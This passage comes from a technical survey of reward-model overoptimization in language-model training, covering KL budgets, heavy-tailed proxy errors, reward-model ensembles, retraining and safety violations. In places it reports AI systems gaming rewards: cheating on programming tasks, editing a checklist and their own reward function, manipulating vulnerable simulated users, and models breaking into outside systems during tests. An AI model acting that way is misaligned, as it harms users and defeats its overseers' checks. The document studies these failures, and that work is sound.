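| Outputs drawn (n) | Steady gain, r = u | Rise then fall, r = u − u⁴ | Fall then rise, r = 1 − u + u⁴ | Immediate decline, r = 1 − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
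| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

True quality rises steadily when a higher proxy score always goes with higher average quality. The noisy proxy described earlier is one case. Wahi gives a simpler one, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward and so still ranks the outputs perfectly.

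True reward rises and then falls only if the proxy is accurate for most outputs but inaccurate for the ones it scores highest. Khalaf and colleagues built such a proxy for 60,000 responses to one prompt. It equalled the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. As n increased in best-of-n sampling, the true reward rose and then fell. Even when the proxy was inaccurate for only 5 per cent of responses, ordinary best-of-n gave noticeably worse results than a more cautious selection rule from about n = 50. This makes sense because a sample of 50 has a 92 per cent chance of containing at least one response from the top 5 per cent.

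Wahi's exact calculation with five possible outputs shows why true reward can rise before it falls. The proxy gives its highest score to an output with a true reward of only 0.1, which the starting policy produces once in 200 tries. Best-of-n raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68 at n = 8, because such a small sample rarely includes the bad output. At n = 100, the bad output appears in 39 per cent of samples, and best-of-n always selects it when it does, so the average falls to 0.29. At n = 1,000, it appears in more than 99 per cent of samples, and the average is 0.10.

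True reward can decline immediately if the proxy's error is moved to a common output. Wahi's second proxy gives its highest score to an output with a true reward of 0, which the starting policy produces half the time. The proxy ranks the other four outputs in the correct order, but this one error is so common that selection lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18 at n = 2 and to 0.05 at n = 4.

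True quality falls and then rises, a pattern Khalaf and colleagues call "reward grokking", only if the proxy is most misleading in the middle of its range. For example, a reward model might give low scores to cautious answers, medium scores to confident but mistaken ones, and the highest scores to confident answers with correct details. Light selection would replace cautious answers with confident mistakes, and only heavy selection would find the confident, correct answers. A developer who stopped at the first measured decline in quality would abandon the method too early.

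### What a hidden turning point requires

True quality can peak beyond the starting policy only if optimization helps at first. Best-of-n helps at first exactly when the output the proxy scores higher, out of two from the starting policy, has a higher true reward on average than the other. Reward models learn from comparisons between pairs of outputs, so one that has learned anything useful about the starting policy's outputs will probably meet this condition. If it doesn't, as with Wahi's second proxy, the starting policy is better than anything nearby on the curve.

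For the curve to turn down, true quality must also fall as scores rise among the highest-scoring outputs, so the reward model has to systematically score worse outputs higher there. If its errors were only random, or if it had merely stopped distinguishing good outputs from better ones, the curve would level off instead.

Ordinary tests include few of the outputs that the proxy ranks highest. Only about 200 of every 100,000 random comparisons include an output from the top 0.1 per cent of its ranking. A reward model could get all 200 wrong and lose just 0.2 percentage points of accuracy, yet best-of-1,000 selects an output from that top 0.1 per cent 63 per cent of the time. Two reward models could therefore have the same loss on unseen comparisons even if only one of them made systematic mistakes at the top. This is a reason to doubt Gao and colleagues' suggestion that models with the same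 loss will withstand optimization equally well.

Finally, true quality declines only if the developer's method can reach those outputs. Wahi optimized the first proxy, the one with the rare bad output, in two other ways. A method that could change the output probabilities freely raised the average true reward to about 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. A restricted method, meant to represent changes to a model's instructions, could shift the probabilities in only one way and by a limited amount. Under this method, the average true reward ended at 0.60, with hardly any decline, because the method could not concentrate probability on the bad output.

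Rasmussen's diagram always includes a boundary of acceptable performance, and only its distance is uncertain. But a developer who optimizes against a reward model can't assume that there is a turning point in true quality.

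## What determines where the turning point lies

Gao and colleagues found that two policies of very different sizes, optimized against the same proxy reward model with the same method, reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. With another method, proxy or dataset, the peak can come at a very different KL divergence, or not at all, so a developer can't measure it once and stop at that point in every later run.

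### What a nat of KL divergence buys

KL divergence adds up over independent choices, whether or not they affect the quality of the answer. Suppose the initial policy chooses between two equally good words at 30 places in an answer, picking each word half the time. A policy that always picks the first word has a KL divergence of 30 × 0.69 ≈ 21 nats from the initial policy, but its answers are just as good. If the initial policy also includes a necessary warning about a drug in half of its answers, never including the warning adds only 0.69 nats.

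Pinsker's inequality implies that if a policy's KL divergence from its starting point is K nats, the probability of any type of output can have changed by at most √(K/2). That is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats and 50 points at 0.5 nats. The bound reaches 100 points at 2 nats, so it rules nothing out beyond there, where most of the published overoptimization curves lie.

Reinforcement learning produces much more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar rise in proxy reward, partly because each of its many updates can alter wording that has no effect on the proxy or the true reward.

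Researchers measure the policy's KL distance from its starting point differently for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the exact formula for best-of-n. For reinforcement learning, they averaged half the square of the log probability ratio, because the plain average of the ratio's log is noisy and can come out negative. The two averages agree only when the policy has barely moved. If every answer had a log ratio of 10, the plain average would be 10 nats and the other would be 50, so the same turning point could appear at 10 on one plot and 50 on another.

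### A fall within a hundredth of a nat

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, report that quality fell at a far smaller KL divergence than in any of the earlier experiments. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy was a hand-written formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was correct. They tested three early checkpoints on 84 questions.

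| Training step | Logged KL divergence | Proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 42 (50%) |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 37 (44%) |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 28 (33%) |

The KL figures come from the training log for a single batch, and the paper does not specify whether they are per answer or per token (a word or part of a word). Answers averaged 136 tokens near the start of training and about 250 in its second half. If the figures are per token, 0.00725 works out to roughly 1 to 1.8 nats per answer, which is small but not extraordinary.

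If the logged KL values are per answer, the measured fall in accuracy is hard to believe. By Pinsker's inequality, the share of correct answers could have moved at most 2 percentage points from its starting value by step 15 and at most 6 by step 45, so the two checkpoints could differ by at most 8 points. The measured difference is 17 points, with a standard error of about 7.5 points for 84 questions. Either the logged values are per token, or about half of the fall is noise, or the policy had moved much further on the test questions than on the training batch.

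The later collapse is not in doubt. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped from 50 to 7 per cent, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer had dropped from 90 to 11 per cent. The model had to put its answer last and could write no more than 256 tokens, but the proxy rewarded responses longer than that. Responses grew until they reached the limit, which may have cut off the answer line. Alternatively, the model may have learned not to commit to an answer. Sahoo and Shenk note that a test with a higher limit would distinguish the two explanations. If truncation is the main cause, the point at which accuracy falls depends on the token limit, which appears in neither the proxy nor the KL divergence.

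### Proxies with heavy-tailed errors

Developers limit KL divergence hoping that a policy close to its starting point cannot exploit the reward model much. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that whether this works depends on how often the proxy makes extreme errors. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, as it does for financial returns. Otherwise its tail is light.

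With a heavy tail, a policy can gain proxy reward almost free of charge. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of outputs that score above t to 1/t. The policy then scores at least t about 1/t of the time, which adds roughly 1 or more to its average proxy reward. The KL cost is approximately

(1/t) × ln [(1/t) / P(U > t)]

where P(U > t) is the chance that the starting policy's output scores above t. The next table gives the exact cost for a heavy tail, where this chance is 1/t³, and a light one, where it is e^−t.

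| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding t | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.00 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as the threshold t rises. Raising the probability to 10/t would give ten times the reward, and the divergence would still shrink to zero, so the proxy reward can grow without bound within any KL limit. With the light tail, the divergence settles at 1 nat. If the rewards followed a normal distribution, whose tail is lighter still, it would already be 5 nats at t = 10.

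True quality hardly changes in the heavy-tailed case, provided that V itself has a light tail. If V is normal with standard deviation σ, the bound that Aouad and colleagues proved allows a gain of at most 0.06σ at 0.0017 nats, and by symmetry a loss of the same size. The proxy reward can therefore rise sharply while quality stays almost unchanged, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. This would not appear as a hump on a plot of quality against KL divergence, because all of these policies lie close to the origin.

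The proof shows that such policies exist but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which leaves room for true quality to improve. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL divergence. They argue that once the policy reaches the cap, it can gain more by making its rare exploits more extreme than by improving its typical answers. A developer can prevent this by setting upper and lower limits on the reward, but the limits can introduce a new error. For example, once a trading system's loss is large enough to reach the lower limit, the system has no incentive to keep the loss from growing.

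If V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit, so there is no turning point. An example in the paper shows why independence is essential. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for outputs with quality above 1 or below −1, but for those in between it has a normal error with variance 4. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Suppose a developer keeps only the outputs whose proxy reward exceeds some threshold.

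| Lowest proxy reward kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.57 |

Quality peaks early and then falls by more than half, because very high scores come almost entirely from mediocre outputs whose errors happen to raise their scores. The eventual limit is 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of these mediocre outputs need a smaller error to pass a high threshold. The fall in the middle still supports their point.

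To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normal, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible.

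The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model would almost never have written it. Its log probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would be

0.01 × (1,339.7 − 4.6) = 13.35 nats

from its start, and would gain only 0.01 × 1.90 = 0.019 in proxy reward. Best-of-n would have to draw about 1.7 million outputs to move as far, and Kwa and colleagues expect that ordinary selection of that strength would gain far more.

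This is good evidence against easy exploits of these two models, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences. It also leaves the decline that Gao and colleagues measured unexplained, since light-tailed, independent errors should not have caused it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, and that whatever makes an output score too highly also tends to make it worse. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

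### How much optimization the comparisons can support

A developer who wants to optimize further can train the reward model on more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues used a simplified model to calculate how much further this allows them to go. The model has a large pool of possible responses, each with a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The developer collects M comparisons without knowing the prompt, and the policy then uses them to choose a suitable response.

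The KL budget K limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of those suit the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. The policy can do no better than pick the best of the roughly 2pM suitable responses that appear in the data. Since the expected maximum of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number, the two limits together are

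gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also describe a procedure that comes close to this limit. The developer takes about √(2M) responses and compares every pair to get their complete ranking. To stay within K nats, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable responses at random and chooses the highest-ranked. When K and the number of suitable responses are both large, the gain is about σ√(2 × min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Taking a square root halves the logarithm, so the gain is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2.

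The next table uses σ = 1 and an invented p of 0.01. The middle column gives the budget at which the two limits are equal. Above that budget, the data rather than the budget limit the gain.

| Comparisons (M) | Matching KL budget (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 6,000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 3.8 |
| 300,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

Having five hundred times as much data less than doubles the possible gain. The matching KL budget grows with the logarithm of M, so once M is large, doubling the data allows 0.69 more nats and ten times the data allows 2.3 more. The KL divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, so a developer with twice as many comparisons can draw twice as many outputs.

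The rule gives how the budget should grow but not its starting value, which depends on p, a number representing how well comparisons made on some prompts carry over to others. Nobody has measured p for a real reward model. If p were 0.1 instead of 0.01, every budget in the table would be about 2 nats larger.

### Testing the law on trained reward models

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues enlarged their proxies' training data by adding prompts. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the datasets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to 300,000 on 1,000 prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any amount of optimization. They then fitted formulas of the form a + b × f(M) to ten such peaks.

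For the smallest proxy with consistent labels and best-of-n, the square root of ln M accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation between peaks, ln M for 99.0 per cent, the square root of M for 80.3 per cent and M itself for 57.1 per cent. The data clearly rule out M and its square root, but for several of the settings tested they hardly distinguish ln M from its square root.

| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(ln M) | ln M |
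|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Consistent | Best-of-n | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| 0.6 billion | Consistent | Reweighting | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Random | Best-of-n | 95.1% | 95.4% |
| 0.6 billion | Random | Reweighting | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 1.7 billion | Random | Reweighting | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion | Consistent | Reweighting | 97.0% | 96.3% |

Plain ln M fitted slightly better than the square root for the smallest proxy with random labels. The difference between the two formulas was not statistically significant in the first five rows, but it was for both larger proxies with consistent labels, where the square root fitted better.

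The formulas using ln M and its square root are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of ln M stays within about 4 per cent of its total rise from a straight line in ln M. If the two formulas agreed at both ends of that range, then at 300 million comparisons ln M would predict about 14 per cent more improvement over the smallest dataset than the square root would. The experiments therefore support slow, roughly logarithmic growth in the peak gain, but the reason to prefer the square root is mainly that the theory predicts it.

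Aouad and colleagues tested the height of the peaks but did not fit a formula to the KL divergence at which each peak occurred, so the advice to let the budget grow like ln M rests on the theorem.

### A proxy that never misleads

However, the theorem doesn't predict a fall in gold reward. The proxy in the proof is the posterior mean, which is a response's expected gold reward given the comparisons. Any policy's expected gold reward therefore equals its expected proxy reward, so raising the proxy reward can't lower the gold reward in expectation. Gold reward plateaus once a developer exceeds the matching budget.

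In this model, the posterior mean gives a response that appears in no comparison exactly the average score, so optimization does not favor it. A trained reward model instead extrapolates to such responses. The one in the earlier example gave its highest score to a useless 600-word answer, whereas a correct posterior mean would have accounted for the possibility that long answers are worse.

Aouad and colleagues warn that a budget growing faster than ln(pM) risks overoptimization. The warning is reasonable for a trained reward model, but it requires an assumption about the proxy's mistakes that their theorem does not contain. Beyond the matching budget, further optimization stops being useful, and how soon it becomes harmful depends on how the proxy scores responses unlike those in its training data.

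### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes on unfamiliar answers, a developer can use their disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues trained ensembles of five reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random starting values of the scoring component and the order of the data. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

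Suppose five models give one answer scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, and give another answer 2.5 each. The first answer has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5, because one model gave it a 7. But its lowest score is 2, and a penalty of half the variance reduces its mean from 3 to 1, while the second answer stays at 2.5 on both measures. The second answer therefore ranks higher under both cautious rules.

The experiments used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, a gold model with 7 billion and, in the main runs, reward models with 44 million. Coste and colleagues also reversed a quarter of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among people. With best-of-n, neither cautious rule showed any decline up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, but the mean declined when the labels were noisy. All three rules beat a single reward model, by about 30 per cent with clean labels and up to 75 per cent with noisy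 ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. A penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, and the policy was significantly worse. Gao and colleagues had found that a KL penalty only stops the policy earlier on the same curve. An ensemble changes the curve, so the policy can go further before its gold reward falls.

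The result for best-of-n means that any turning point lies beyond 8.4 nats, or is too shallow to see before then. Mistakes that all five models share would still be there to exploit. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse how much protection remains when errors overlap. If J models have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as reliable as that of

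J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one test, four models were worth only about 1.5. That implies a correlation of 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of models would be worth no more than 1.8. The true figure may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another learned judge, and any noise in that judge looks like an error that all the models share.

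They also prove a limit on how much the ensemble can be expected to overrate the answer it selects. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and ignoring any constant offset for the prompt, the expected overstatement from n candidates is at most √(2v ln n), where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. Four correlated models worth 1.5 independent ones reduce v by a third, so they have the same limit at n = 1,000 (5.9 nats) as a single model has at n = 100 (3.6 nats). Four fully independent models would have that limit at n = 100 million. The limit applies to overrated scores rather than the turning point, but it gives an idea of how much more optimization a correlated ensemble can allow.

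Penalizing disagreement between reward models doesn't help when they all share an error. If every model overrates flattering answers by the same amount, they agree perfectly, and their scores are identical to those of accurate models judging answers that really are better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these two cases apart. In earlier experiments they review, differences between the models before fine-tuning helped more than differences introduced during it, but all the models in an ensemble still shared some failures.

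In their own comparison, they found less benefit from caution than Coste and colleagues did. They used five judges to choose among up to 32 solutions to school mathematics problems. On average, the five together chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than a single judge did. None of the cautious rules clearly beat the plain mean. However, choosing among 32 solutions applies only 2.5 nats of optimization, and the model that wrote the solutions got just 3 per cent of them right, so this was a weak test of what happens under strong optimization.

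### Retraining the reward model

A developer can also collect comparisons on the policy's latest outputs and train a new reward model. By Gao and colleagues' estimate, dividing a total distance d into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold reward. The same formula can be used to find where the new peak would be. Setting the slope to zero gives

d = k × exp(α/β − 1)

so k rounds put the turning point k times as far away, and its height also grows k times. With the invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round peaks at a distance of 4.5, with a gain of 1.8. Four rounds would peak at a distance of 17.9, or 321 nats, with a gain of 7.2. In effect, the policy climbs the same hill four times, stopping at the top each time and starting again with a fresh reward model.

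Wolf and colleagues found that the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, whereas the formula predicts that every round will add as much as the first. In their first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence when each round restarted from the original policy, so retraining did extend the safe range.

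Wolf and colleagues' experiment differs from Gao and colleagues' calculation in two important ways. Gao and colleagues assumed that each round continues from the previous policy, the design that did worst in the experiment. In the calculation, the gain is also highest when every round stops at its own peak, but Wolf and colleagues trained for a fixed 6,000 steps per round, so a policy could pass the peak and carry the damage into the next round.

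The rule that the KL budget should grow like ln M doesn't determine how far retraining moves the turning point either, because Aouad and colleagues assume that the developer chooses the pairs to compare without any information about their quality. Retraining instead collects comparisons of the current policy's outputs, where the old reward model was most likely to be wrong. A thousand of these comparisons may be more useful than a thousand from the starting policy.

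Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In each round, the two distributions at first became more alike as the policy approached the outputs the new reward model had been trained on. They then became less alike at high KL divergence. This happened fastest in the first round, but it still happened in the fourth.

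## Whether falling quality means falling safety

Optimization can move average quality and safety in opposite directions. An overoptimization curve plots the average score of a policy's outputs, while Rasmussen's boundary concerns accidents, which are rare and severe. The closest thing to accidents in an experiment is a count of violations, the times an output breaks a stated safety constraint.

Suppose that an excellent answer is worth 2, an ordinary one 1, a useless one 0 and a dangerous one −10.

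| Policy | Excellent | Ordinary | Useless | Dangerous | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 79.9% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.19 |
| Bolder policy | 60% | 39% | 0% | 1% | 1.49 |
| More cautious policy | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0% | 0.70 |

If optimization produces the bolder policy, average quality rises by a quarter, but dangerous answers become ten times as common. With the more cautious policy, average quality falls by about two fifths and dangerous answers disappear.

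A developer could try to include danger in the average by giving dangerous answers a much lower value, but in this example the bolder policy still has the higher average unless that value is below −43. Reward models can hardly learn such a value from comparisons. A labeller who rejects a dangerous answer records the same choice as one who rejects a slightly clumsy answer, and the Bradley–Terry rule bases the gap between scores on how consistently people choose, not on how much harm an answer does. On that rule's scale, a gap of 44 between an ordinary and a dangerous answer would mean labellers preferred the dangerous one about once in ten billion billion comparisons.

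### What the gold reward leaves out

The curves of Gao and colleagues show preference scores, not harm. Their gold model was trained on InstructGPT data. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the labellers of that data treated helpfulness to the user as the most important criterion, above truthfulness and harmlessness. Labellers prioritized truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A gold model trained on such labels could score an answer higher for being more helpful even if it was also more harmful.

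Gao and colleagues also point out that labels can differ from what people really want. Their example is a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without actually grasping it. Their experiments can't detect this kind of failure because they treat the gold model's scores as the truth. Aouad and colleagues used a newer and much larger gold model, but it is also a reward model and doesn't measure harm either.

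### Failures too rare to move the average

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, users told a chatbot therapist about urges such as taking drugs or stealing. The researchers made 2 per cent of these users vulnerable, meaning they gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged their urges. The model learned to encourage the vulnerable users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were the same as before training.

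Harm to a small share of users would barely show in an average over all users. If training raised answer quality by 0.1 for 98 per cent of users, average quality would still rise unless quality fell by more than 4.9 for each of the other 2 per cent.

A safety score can improve while the harm continues. Williams and colleagues added conversations from safety datasets, which made up as much as three quarters of the training data in some runs. This improved the model's scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce its harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group of users, but because language models played the users, it doesn't show how often this would happen with real ones.

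Some failures are even rarer. In an earlier experiment by Anthropic, models that had learned to cheat by altering a checklist went on to modify their own reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials. At that rate, a sample of 500 outputs has about a 50% chance of containing no such case. If each case lowered the gold reward by 10 standard deviations, the average would fall by only 0.014 standard deviations.

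Developers have missed severe failures in released models too. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress. In September 2026, after Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment that severe.

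### Violations in a robot experiment

Khattar and colleagues counted safety violations separately from task success in their robot experiment. Each of the 60 cases had safety constraints, such as grasping an object in a particular way or avoiding contact with obstacles and simulated human hands. The researchers ran each case ten times in every condition.

The simulator, called the verifier, chose among the n candidate movements by predicting the next five control steps for each and giving safety and progress equal weight. The researchers tested three faulty verifiers. One added random errors, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, to the predicted positions of objects. The other two simulated an arm that responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. These faults affected only the choice of movement, not how the robot carried it out.

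| Cases and verifier | Candidates (n) | Completed without a violation | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 cases, accurate verifier | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 49.8% | 10.3% → 4.5% |
| All 60 cases, faulty verifiers | 1 → 75 | 43.8% → 47.0% | 10.3% → 9.1% |
| Human safety, hardest level, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, easiest level, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
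| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

Across all cases, the faulty verifiers achieved only about a fifth of the possible reduction in violations. If the runs are independent, the fall from 10.3 to 9.1 per cent is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so violations may not have changed. The difference between 9.1 and 4.5 per cent is too large to be chance. On average, optimizing against a faulty verifier did not make the robot more dangerous, but it lost most of the safety improvement an accurate verifier would have provided.

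Khattar and colleagues chose the groups and tasks in the last four rows because they showed the effect, so these rows are not evidence of how common it is. When they used 18 runs per case, violations in the human-safety group still rose, from 13 to 20 per cent, but the pattern in the obstacle group was weaker. The average proxy reward also fell in both groups between 30 and 75 candidates, so neither group clearly shows a decline hidden by a rising proxy reward.

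The soda and banana tasks had only ten runs at each n, but they show that quality or safety can change without the other. With more candidates, the robot more often failed to hand over the soda can but never broke a constraint. It placed the banana every time, but the number of runs with a violation doubled from four to eight. A curve of task completion would therefore suggest a decline in safety on the soda task, where there was none, and would not show the decline on the banana task.

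### Unsafe movements that look safe

The robot can make an unsafe movement for two reasons. In some cases the verifier predicts the violation, but a high progress score outweighs the penalty. A developer can prevent this by discarding every candidate with a predicted violation. In other cases the verifier wrongly predicts no violation, so discarding flagged candidates does not help.

To count the second kind, Khattar and colleagues took saved decisions from 40 of the cases, using the verifier with noisy positions. For each decision, they considered the first n candidates, discarded those with a predicted violation and chose the remaining one with the most predicted progress. The number of unsafe movements chosen this way rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. The verifier had predicted no violation for any of them, so no filter based on its safety predictions could remove them.

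More candidates give the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose all the candidates at some decision are unsafe, and the verifier has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly clearing each one. The chance that at least one passes is 23 per cent with 5 candidates and 98 per cent with 75.

The counts of 95 and 161, however, cover different sets of decisions. With 5 candidates, the filter rejected every candidate at 268 decisions, and the researchers left those decisions out of the count. With 75 candidates, at least one always passed. The count rose by only 66, so the whole increase could have come from those 268 decisions. In that case, a robot that stopped whenever no candidate passed might be safer with fewer candidates, although the researchers did not test whether stopping would be safe.

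The other two verifiers don't have this problem, because the number of decisions was almost the same at every n. As n grew, the robot's missed unsafe choices rose from 17 to 50 when the simulated arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too responsive. Softened selection, which does not always take the highest-scoring candidate, reduced violations somewhat in both conditions.

A developer who saw only the verifier's predictions would instead think the robot gets safer as n grows, because the filter more often finds a movement with no predicted violation.

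### Averages that hide sudden changes

Gao and colleagues' fitted curves decline smoothly, but other experiments have found abrupt changes. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained policies against nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They varied policy size by factors of a hundred to ten thousand. With five of the proxies, larger policies earned less true reward. In four of those cases, true reward dropped sharply at a critical size, where the policy's behavior also changed. The researchers call this a phase transition.

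One of the traffic tasks resembles the simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used, and its proxy for short commutes is average speed. Smaller policies joined the motorway and slowed the other cars slightly. Only the larger policies blocked the slip road, which raised both the average speed and the average commute time. A developer could not have predicted this from the results for smaller policies, and Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

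These results do not directly contradict the smooth curves, because their horizontal axis is mainly policy size. Each point is a separate policy, so a jump between two sizes doesn't mean that a single policy would change abruptly during training. When the researchers varied the length of training in the Atari game, the true reward first rose with the proxy and then fell, as on an ordinary overoptimization curve.

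In the insulin task, the true reward fell while the simulated patient became safer. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment. Larger policies reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin. At $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, the extra insulin cost more than the avoided visits saved.

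Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained language models 325 times on programming tasks with known loopholes and recorded the first step in each run at which at least half of the sampled answers cheated. This step varied considerably between runs with identical settings. When they used the median of five runs to predict the median of five others, the typical error was 24 per cent.

Averaging over such runs can hide sudden changes. Suppose ten runs each switch from no cheating to constant cheating in a single step, the first at step 100, the next at step 120 and so on up to step 280. The average rate of cheating then rises gradually, by 10 percentage points every 20 steps, and is 50 per cent at step 190, although no run is ever at 50 per cent. Averaging over prompts, as Gao and colleagues did, can hide sudden changes in the same way.

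Cheating can also begin without any fall in the average true reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true reward dropped when two of the models began to cheat, but it only levelled off for two others. A developer who waited for a decline would have missed the cheating in those two.

In theory, a very small error in the proxy can also completely change which policy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a proxy that rewards reaching the goal but also gives some reward for reaching a means to it. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 100 but takes 1,000 steps to reach each time, an average of 0.1 per step. The best policy still pursues the goal if the proxy gives 0.09 per step for staying at the means, but stays at the means forever if the proxy gives 0.11. However, this jump comes from a change in the proxy, not from greater optimization pressure, so a policy in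 training could still get worse gradually.

### Catastrophe in the limit of optimization

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless its proxy contains an enormous amount of information about the true reward. The paper's agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes the expected proxy reward exactly. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

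Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a policy that contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and lies still, which is useless but does little harm. The second is the best expected result from a capable agent that pursues an objective unrelated to the true reward. They expect this to be much worse, because the agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between the two baselines, which someone has to choose, as with the acceptability limit on a reward curve.

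To stay above the threshold, the proxy needs at least this much information about the true reward:

bits needed ≥ D / p

D is the KL divergence, in bits, between two coin tosses. The first coin comes up heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the second with a probability equal to the second baseline plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average probability, over the possible environments, that a capable agent would bring it about, and the other quantity, p, is the highest of these averages.

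If the two coins have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, D is about 4 bits. A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, so the developer needs at least this many comparisons:

| Highest attainability of any outcome (p) | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 400 |
| 1 in a million | 4 million |
| 1 in a billion | 4 billion |

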